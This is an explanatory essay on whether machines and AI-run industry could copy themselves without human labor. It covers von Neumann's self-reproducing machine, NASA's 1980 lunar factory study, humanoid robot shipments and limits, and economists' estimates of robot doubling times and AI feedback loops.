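Von Neumann's design uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. The tape therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in both ways too, and von Neumann worked out the logic before anyone knew DNA's structure.

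This answers the logical objection, but von Neumann's machine is supplied with its spare parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. This would be very easy for the robot, because whoever made the rest of the new one would have done nearly all the work. A claim that a machine can copy itself therefore means little unless we know what the machine gets from outside.

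### A factory for the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group in California designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. Mining robots would dig up the soil, and a chemical plant would extract the useful elements. Other machines would turn these materials into electronics and parts made of basalt, iron and aluminum. Robots would assemble the parts into more machines, and a roof of solar cells would power the site.

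The factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed" that took a working year to unpack into a disk 120 meters across. It could then produce 100 tonnes of its own components each working year, enough for one copy of itself. (The group's growth table counts a working year as two calendar years, presumably because the factory would run on sunlight and half of each lunar month is dark.)

The group mostly chose these numbers in advance. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried, and one year was a trial value. The group then estimated that the equipment would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes and use 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle. The design is reasonable evidence that a self-replicating factory is possible, but very weak evidence about how large it would be or how fast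 it could copy itself. Electronics are a particular problem because one of today's most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips weighs more than 100 tonnes by itself.

### The few percent a factory can't make

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and know-how that it can supply itself. Freitas and Gilbreath apply the idea to matter, energy and information. A lunar factory that could make all its parts but needed engineers on Earth to direct it would have closure in matter but not in information.

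If a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and 1,000 copies need 4,000 tonnes.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,000 tonnes |
| 100% | none | none |

A factory can't produce a working copy without the 4 tonnes from its supplier, even if it makes the other 96% itself. If the supplier could send only 40 tonnes a year, the system could add only ten factories a year, even if it already had thousands.

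The 96% figure is the top of a 90–96% range that Freitas and Gilbreath take from studies of space factories not meant to replicate themselves. They use the term "vitamin parts" for parts a factory can't make itself, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are light but very hard to make, so measuring closure by mass can be misleading. If the missing 4% includes all the chips, the factory still depends on the semiconductor industry.

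For the lunar factory, the group calculated only whether the soil contained enough of each chemical element. The design used 18 elements, and 45 kilograms of soil would supply enough of them for each kilogram of machinery. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Designers could therefore make replication much easier by sticking to common elements. But having plenty of silicon doesn't enable a factory to make chips, so a factory could reach full closure in materials and still be far from full closure in parts.

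Engineers can add a machine to make a missing part, but that machine has its own parts, which may require more machines. Freitas and Gilbreath show that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. Starting from 1,000 kinds of parts, an average of 0.5 would lead to 2,000 in total, and an average of 0.9 to 10,000. They were confident that the process does end, because human industry already makes all its own machines, but they didn't know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

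Human industry also shows that no individual machine has to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrialized nation as a self-replicating "organism" made of people and machines. A robot that only welds can be part of a self-replicating industry. But a humanoid robot that can assemble another humanoid isn't enough for a self-replicating industry without people if people still make the motors and chips.

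The lunar factory also doesn't have to be complete when it lands. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and it would gradually make more of its own parts and need less human control. This would be easier on Earth, where a partly automated industry could buy whatever it couldn't make.

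### From quartz to a working data center

Together, the world's factories, mines and power stations can already make nearly everything needed to build more of themselves, as long as people work in them. For AI systems to do without people, machines would have to take over the human jobs in the chain that produces and runs chips.

| Stage | What happens there | Examples of work people still do |
|---|---|---|
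| Mining | machines dig up quartz, copper and other ores | operating and repairing equipment at remote sites |
| Wafers | furnaces turn quartz into silicon, which other machines purify, grow into crystals and slice | servicing furnaces, handling chemicals |
| Lithography machines | suppliers make lenses, lasers and thousands of other parts for the machines that print circuits | building, installing and adjusting the machines |
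| Chip factories | wafers go through hundreds of steps of coating, printing and etching | repairing equipment, tracing faults, changing settings |
| Data centers | builders put up halls and fill them with servers, cooling and cables | construction, wiring, replacing failed parts |
| Power | stations, lines and transformers supply electricity | construction, inspection, repairs after storms |

Trucks, ships and warehouses connect all these stages, and people also load and maintain them. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra called for a detailed map of this chain, showing the people, machines and power plants each stage needs. Without one, her figure of tens of millions of people is a rough guess that depends on where the count stops. Including the farmers who feed the chip engineers would raise the number, but robots that replaced the engineers wouldn't need those farmers.

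Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the chain includes thousands of minor components. A company could make a fortune by automating chip production but has much less reason to automate production of an obscure valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. She compares physical work to mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. If robots learn in the same way, nobody will need to develop a special machine for each minor job. But that requires robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks, which current robots can't do reliably.

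### What humanoid robots do now

Humanoid robots are the most direct attempt to build a machine that can take over human jobs without any change to the workplace. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports that Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year.

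Other counts differ widely. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted 19,100 for the same six months, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports an industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of an industry body, who puts China's total above 40,000. Different definitions of a humanoid robot may explain part of the gap. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree complains that its rival AgiBot counts wheeled robots with human-shaped torsos.

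Most of these robots don't do factory work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Research and collecting training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 3,900 of the 22,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global reports a much larger share, over 70%, for industrial and commercial uses. But the two firms may be describing the same robots, since entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics also add up to 70%. An ninh Thủ đô says the number doing economically valuable work is still relatively small.

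Price is becoming less of an obstacle. IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* lists Unitree's G1 at $13,500 and 1X's household robot NEO at $20,000. It also describes an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where robots made by the company Figure did one simple factory task. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours and helped build 30,000 cars. These appear to be the makers' own figures. If they are right, the robots loaded about 72 parts an hour, or three per car, and together worked fewer hours over the 11 months than one full-time employee would.

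Even if these robots could do any job, there would be far too few of them. At 50,000 a year, building 10 million would take 200 years. Production would have to grow enormously, which seems unlikely unless the robots become useful enough that companies want millions of them.

### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks humanoids mainly need better control, as self-driving cars did. If she is right, companies could install better software on every existing robot almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are the problem, in which case someone will have to design and manufacture better ones.

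If a person can do a job by controlling a robot but the robot's own software can't, the problem is the software. Binder's examples of people doing skilled work through remote manipulators support Cotra here. Customers also use a large share of humanoids to collect training data, which suggests that many companies are betting on better control.

But a person who fails the test might have done better with a better interface to the robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on this problem. Operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, have no useful sense of touch, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. From videos, Holson estimates that robots trained this way are precise to about 1–3 centimeters, which is good enough for folding towels but not for connecting a cable.

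Brooks thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, or use suction cups. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he says none is strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

Brooks's main argument is that more video won't make up for missing information about touch. Figure and Tesla hope that robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people at work, but a video shows only where the fingers go, not how hard they press or what they feel. Brooks accepts that computers learned to recognize speech from large amounts of data, but he points out that engineers first processed the sound using decades of telephone research into which parts of a voice people need to hear.

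Collier mentioned the common reply that robots may not need human touch. Self-driving cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for the limits of their cameras, and a robot's hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. IBTimes Australia reports that Figure's latest robot has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of 3 grams. Such a sensor could provide some of the data Brooks wants, though a robot would still have to learn to use it. Binder's example of people who weld and farm with hook prostheses is also a problem for Brooks's argument, because a skilled brain can evidently do a lot with a crude hand.

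Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that humanoids will do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. His evidence doesn't support that much confidence, and his company, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. He is more convincing about current training methods than about what engineers might develop over the next 20 years.

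A self-replicating industry might not need human-like hands, because it could change the work to suit the robots. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could probably do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. According to Brooks, shipping companies have already made a similar change by adopting soft packages, partly because suction cups can grip them easily.

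### Breakdowns and the last 1% of the work

Lee worries about durability at least as much as about hands. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Robots now on sale are much cheaper, and IBTimes Australia reports a four-hour battery life for NEO. Neither fact shows how long the motors last.

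Without people, robots would have to fix one another, so closure includes repair. Suppose a robot runs for 50 hours before something breaks, and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it. Repairs would take a fifth of the robots' working time, not counting the time spent making spare parts. If each repair took 50 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else.

Cotra asked whether Lee would trust a trend if production of good robots kept doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but thought it much harder to predict when robots would become reliable. He thinks an AI would need far more than a thousand robot bodies, but conceded that if a thousand were enough, frequent breakdowns would matter little because the AI could keep repairing or replacing them.

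Even reliable robots may leave some tasks to people. Lee expects companies to prefer simple machines that do 90% or more of a job and to have a person bring the parts and make repairs. Cotra suggested that an AI civilization might eventually need millions of robots but only thousands of people to do the remaining work. Lee disagreed because that work is spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people would have to climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces.

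Suppose 30 million people sustain AI today and robots take over 99% of their work. The remaining 1% would fill 300,000 full-time jobs, or more if people had to wait at each site until they were needed. If production then grew a hundredfold by the same methods, it would need 30 million people again. Automating most of the work can therefore make an industry much larger without reducing the number of people it needs.

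Lee uses Waymo, the driverless taxi company, to show how hard the last part of automating a task can be. He says its software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means a hundred times fewer failures. This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but it doesn't show that the last 1% of mining or cable repair will always need people, since Waymo did eventually get its cars to work.

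Robots of steel and plastic might also be the wrong technology. Lee notes that a cut finger heals, and that engineers can build airplanes but not a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might instead direct laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells show that small self-replicating systems are possible, but nobody knows how to make one that could build and run a data center.

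### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

The three devices in von Neumann's machine start with a complete description of themselves. Chip factories don't have one, so if their engineers disappeared, they would lack closure in information, in the NASA study's terms.

Lee doubts that automating these engineers' work would be as profitable as Cotra expects. He assumes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix things, so replacing them would save some wages without making the factory much faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't produce as many as AI companies want, and attempts to build factories in the United States have run into a shortage of trained staff. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable but suspects that the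 main obstacle to building them is the difficulty of passing on this expertise.

If so, companies have a strong reason to record what their engineers do, and can do so while the engineers are still there to answer questions. A gradual handover would therefore be easier than Lee's scenario, in which everyone vanishes and leaves only the textbooks.

AI might also work out the missing knowledge by experiment, as Cotra suggests, but in a chip factory this could be slow. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a leading factory, so if a fault showed up only in the finished chip, the AI could make about four successive attempts a year. It could speed this up by trying many settings at once and inspecting the wafers along the way, but it would still need working equipment to practice on.

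### Are robots already building robots?

Companies have claimed for decades that robots build robots, but a factory where they do can still depend on people. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where industrial robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the plant was expected to have 100 supervisory staff in its first year and 200 after five years. That was less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. The plant presumably also needed steel and chips from other factories, where many more people worked.

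IBTimes Australia reports that Figure is aiming to build 12,000 robots a year at its BotQ factory, and that Tesla is aiming for a million. These targets measure output, not how much of the work robots will do. Even a plant where humanoids assembled every humanoid might be closer to the robot with the fuse than to a self-replicating industry. If final assembly made up 10% of the human labor in a robot, counting everyone from the miners to the chip engineers, people would still be doing the other 90%.

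## How fast could robots that build robots multiply?

If machines could do every job in the chain from the quartz mine to the data center, the number of robots and factories could grow as fast as the existing ones could make more. Three ways of estimating the doubling time all give roughly one to two years, before adjustments for better management or new methods. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Davidson and Hadshar. All three estimates assume that machines no longer need people, so they don't predict when this growth would start.

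### Factories that make factories

Davidson and Hadshar report that American manufacturers used $5.4 billion of capital, meaning machines and buildings, to produce $2.6 billion of value added in 2022. Value added is the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought. If all of that value added were new capital, manufacturers would need about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much capital as they started with.

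Both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, which uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts manufacturing's value added for 2022 at $2.68 trillion. The bureau's figures in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* show that hotels and other accommodation alone had $579 billion of capital that year, so manufacturers must have had far more than $5.4 billion. The mistake doesn't change the result because it cancels out in the division.

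The doubling time of 2.1 years holds only if new factories stand idle until the whole stock has doubled. If each one starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows continuously at 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years. But some output has to replace worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

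Davidson and Hadshar also account for the cost of robots, the ability of automated factories to run day and night, and human wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing capital. They think these effects leave the estimate at about two years or a little less. They then cut it to a year or less because they expect superhuman AI managers to make factories two to four times as productive, so their final figure depends heavily on that guess.

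The method also treats all manufacturing as interchangeable, although a brewery can't make the equipment for a steel mill. And it leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on.

### A robot that pays for itself in five months

Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock puts in three times as many hours, and if AI directs it with the skill of the best workers, it does twice as much per hour. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year, which covers its price in five months.

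That price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot. Suppose the manufacturer spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, which adds $20,000 to the price of each robot. If the number of robots has to double every year, their earnings have to cover a new factory in one year instead of ten. The $20,000 becomes $200,000, so each robot costs $280,000 in total and takes 14 months to earn that much. A slightly longer doubling time would lower the factory's share of the cost, and a robot's earnings would match its total cost at about 13 months.

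| Part of the $100,000 price that pays for the factory | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5 months |
| $20,000 | 13 months |
| $50,000 | 19 months |
| all of it | 24 months |

Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years, which would be very expensive, if possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate a doubling time of one to two years, then halve it because they assume AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

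They rightly put less weight on this method, which values the robot's work at today's wages. Those wages are high because workers are scarce, and they would fall if robots became plentiful. Binder similarly calculates that a $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but he uses this only to show that robot labor would be cheap. He estimates the doubling time from what industries need to buy from one another.

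### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the ore and electricity that aluminum producers buy. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

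John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Suppose an economy produces only steel and machines, and machines do all the work. A machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine shop builds two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each.

If the economy has 300 machines, it grows fastest with 200 in the steelworks and 100 in the shop. The steelworks then makes 2,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the shop to make 200 machines. The number of machines therefore grows at a rate of two-thirds a year and doubles in about 12 months, if new machines start work at once. An even split would be slower, because 150 machines in the steelworks would make only enough steel for 150 new machines, leaving half the shop's capacity unused.

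With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is a list of each industry's output. A gives the goods that each unit of output uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital that each unit of output requires. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which every industry can expand at the same pace with nothing left over. In the example nothing wears out, so D is zero and g is 2/3.

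### A doubling every year or so

Binder applied this method to the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries and are the most recent detailed set. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If half of all output were reinvested and the rest went to people, the economy would double every 20 months.

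His result requires only AI and robots that can do people's work at a competitive cost, not superintelligence, and he assumes no new technology after that. Growth comes from building more of the same factories and robots to run them. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* explains that economists think doubling every input should, in principle, double the output, since someone could set up an identical copy of the existing process. Today nobody can manufacture more workers to go with the factories.

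Binder's series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the obstacles one at a time. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in years.

| What the model includes | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| + cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
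| + construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| + people consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. The 20-month figure seems to leave out some of these obstacles, because the series gives 2.2 years when it includes all of them and assumes round-the-clock shifts.

He also says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but the effect is larger in his own numbers. With round-the-clock shifts, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting delays, if robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing. That is still fast, but the slowdown matters if robots wear out as quickly as Timothy B. Lee fears.

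### Why the first doubling would take several years

In the steel example, all 300 machines made steel or machines. Suppose instead that only 30 of them did, while the other 270 made bread and shoes and couldn't switch. The 30 would multiply at the same rate as before, but the total would take 3.6 years to reach 600. The next doubling would take about 1.6 years and the one after that 1.2 years, because the growing group would make up more and more of the total.

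The American economy has this problem on a large scale. To match Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 7%. Investors would also have to compete for the few machine tools that already exist.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. Binder measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. With round-the-clock shifts, half of output reinvested and a half-year delay before new capital can be used, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most, because most are already used to make things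 people need and the surplus is largely in assets such as housing, which help little in building factories.

In the versions with round-the-clock shifts and few other obstacles, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. For comparison, companies may ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Binder compares his result with an Epoch AI estimate that production could reach 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. That would be fast enough to match his model's early years, but the estimate is also a projection, so the agreement isn't evidence that companies can build robots that quickly.

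### Would robots get easier to make?

Products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve:

- 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries
- 2 to 10 times in energy industries
- 3 times for the economy as a whole
- 0.2 times for computer chips, a famous outlier

If a robot took half as much work and equipment to make, the same factories could produce twice as many, and the doubling time would halve. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. Ten doublings would multiply the number of robots by about a thousand, and even a modest learning curve would greatly shorten the time needed for them. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

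| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|
| it never halves | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Cheaper robots alone wouldn't produce this acceleration. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so construction and machinery would have to become cheaper too. However, in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates that the growth rate American production methods could support fell by more than half between 1947 and 2017. Since 1947, companies have mostly saved labor by using more machinery, which leaves more capital to reproduce.

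Binder argues that cheap robot labor would reverse this incentive. An automated steel mill might do better with the methods of 1947, when mills used more workers and less equipment. It could also do without offices and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. He estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without new technology. Some of this is quite speculative, particularly his assumptions about how flimsy equipment could be.

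Construction delays would matter more as growth sped up. If capital could double in 10 months without delays, waiting half a year for each new factory to open would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. If factories were twice as productive, capital could double in 5 months without delays, or about 8.5 months with the same wait. Doubling productivity would therefore cut the actual doubling time by about 40%, rather than by half.

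Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they don't have to build infrastructure such as power stations, as robots would. Davidson and Hadshar's extrapolations from learning curves are even less reliable. If production grows a billionfold, the estimated doubling time ranges from a few days on conservative assumptions to less than a second on aggressive ones.

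### Tasks that resist automation

Economists' main objection is that the slowest tasks limit production. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model in which every task is essential and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In this model, even unlimited output of most tasks leaves total output finite, because people still have to do the remaining scarce tasks, which they call "weak links".

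Jones and Tonetti find that if automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary, and they depend on using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks companies had automated in the past, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement".

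Binder replies that production could still grow a lot if people had to do only a few of the tasks. If they still had to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 could move to it. With 20 times as many people on that task, production could grow 20-fold, or a little more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. He expects that someone will have found a way to automate the last task by then.

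That expectation relies on new technology, unlike the rest of his calculation. The 20-fold figure also assumes that people can easily move to where the work is. Lee's point about the mine in Chile casts doubt on that assumption, because former office workers in Ohio would be of little help there. Growth could slow well before production had increased 20-fold.

Still, Jones and Tonetti's model differs from Binder's mainly in how soon full automation will come. Growth explodes in their model too once the last weak links are gone, and Binder starts from that point. He says economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. History gives good reason to doubt that the last tasks will be easy to automate,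 but it offers little evidence about an economy in which machines already do all of them.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites the economist William Baumol to argue that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones take up more of the economy and hold back overall growth. Binder accepts this for services such as babysitting, but points out that a shortage of babysitters doesn't stop robots from making steel. He forecasts physical output, so GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories.

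Another criticism, made in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, concerns the economic theory behind forecasts in which AI speeds up growth by producing more ideas. The paper still expects AI to bring enormous changes. Its criticism doesn't apply to Binder's estimate, which assumes no new ideas.

### Metals, energy and chips

Running out of metal is unlikely to stop growth early on. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would add little to total costs. Binder estimates that if the economy were ten times its present size, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne, because miners would have to use poorer ores. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

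Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran on electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, Binder's figures imply a doubling time of about 1.5 years, compared with 1.4 for nuclear power and 0.9 for fossil fuels. These estimates use projected costs for 2030 and leave out construction delays.

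The solar estimate is probably too optimistic. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. A commenter on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* also argues that the energy needed to build a solar-powered factory sets a longer minimum doubling time than Davidson and Hadshar allow.

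Other readers suspect that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complicated and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder thinks this is unlikely, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and companies could start expanding production earlier to allow for the wait. But he concedes that his tables might hide a chip bottleneck within a broader industry category.

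### What a dollar of machinery can hide

Binder would ideally measure steel in tonnes and electricity in kilowatt-hours, but the tables are in dollars. A dollar of machinery might be part of a tractor or part of a machine that prints circuits onto chips. If a growing economy needs more chip-printing machines, the tables treat tractor factories as if they could supply them. The more machinery's share of the economy has to rise, the less likely today's mix of machines is to be the right one.

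Prices also reflect things unrelated to physical capacity. Binder ran the calculation for 18 rich countries and had to exclude Ireland because multinational companies report profits there, which makes Irish capital look far more productive than it is. American figures may contain similar but smaller distortions.

The model also lacks separate capital data for each of its 402 industries. The government reports how much capital industries own for only about 70 broader groups, so Binder assumes that every industry in a group has the same amount of capital per dollar of output, which is the number that matters most for the growth rate. His calculation with only 45 industries gives the United States a growth rate about 11% lower than the detailed version does, so the overall result doesn't depend much on the level of detail. That test can't reveal a single irreplaceable supplier, though, because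 none of the tables are detailed enough to show one.

### Would people choose to grow that fast?

Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay rapid growth by a few years. This is reasonable if the delay happens once, but if every new group of factories has to wait for a grid connection or a planning decision, each doubling takes longer. His four-to-eight-month estimate assumes that permits take no time.

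Growth also depends on how much people reinvest. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments could put the output into arms races, which have no natural limit. Binder expects competition to have a similar effect. If two equal countries could each grow at 80% a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce about twice as much after two years. Even if people reinvested only 20% of output, he finds that utilities would double in under six years, not counting construction delays.

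He uses the same argument about regulation. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so he thinks some government would eventually allow them. But a permissive country couldn't do much alone unless it made its own chips and lithography machines, which today come from a handful of places. A few governments could therefore slow everyone down for a while if they agreed to restrict exports. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

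Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve economic indicators, and in July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation." One indicator measures the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every supplier down the chain. That share would reach 100% if machines could reproduce without any human labor, but so far it has been flat or falling slightly.

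## Which comes first, superintelligence or self-replicating industry?

The estimates of how fast robots could multiply all assume AI that can already do people's work, but they don't specify how intelligent that AI would be. Better software might produce superintelligence while people still ran the mines and chip factories, and the superintelligence could then help design the robots. Or software progress might stall, and AI might advance much further only after robots had built far more chips. The order affects who would control the technology and how long AI systems would depend on people.

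### Three loops and how far each could go

Davidson and colleagues describe one feedback loop in software and two in hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials. The table shows the room for progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Progress "accelerates" if each step takes less time than the last.

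| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, this loop alone | Same, with the loops above added | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 50% | 12 or 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | changing the factories, then printing new chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | building new factories (years) | 80% | 90% | 5 factors of ten, plus 9 more if solar collectors in space captured all the sun's energy |

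Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. For software, they assume that the first human-level AI will take 10²⁹ calculations to train and that a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Learning as efficiently as a person would therefore save five factors of ten. The other seven are their much less certain estimate of how far software could surpass the brain.

They also estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough to improve AI as much as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone would have room for about four more such jumps, chip technology for two, and chip production on Earth for nearly two. Nobody knows how many jumps separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

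Progress is more likely to speed up when loops are combined, because their gains multiply. Suppose that each time the total research on software and chips doubles, software efficiency gains 0.8 of a doubling and chip performance gains 0.5. Either loop would slow down by itself, since it yields less than one doubling for each doubling of research. Together they yield 1.3 doublings of effective compute, so progress speeds up.

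The history of chips is encouraging, since each doubling of the resources spent on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those resources included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' time, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less. In chip production, doubling the number of robots exactly doubles the number they can build. Any improvement in robot design would then make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became harder to extract at a similar rate.

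### When would an explosion need robots?

If the software loop is enough by itself, it is still enough when the other loops are added, so we can subtract the percentages from one another. Software alone would be enough to accelerate progress in 50% of cases, chip research would also be needed in another 25%, and robots as well in another 15%. In the remaining 10%, progress wouldn't accelerate even with all three.

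If the software loop fails, there is an even chance that AI-designed chips would be enough, with people still building the factories. Robots would be necessary for progress to accelerate in only 15 of the 50 cases where software fails. These figures leave out regulation and war, and anyone who thinks the need to run experiments limits software research would put the software loop's chance of success well below 50%.

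More chips matter because, when the number of chips is fixed and the software loop is weak, each doubling takes longer than the last. Better chip designs help only once factories have made the chips. A factory can start on a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry needs about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Increasing the supply much further requires more factories, and the number of people who can build and run them is limited.

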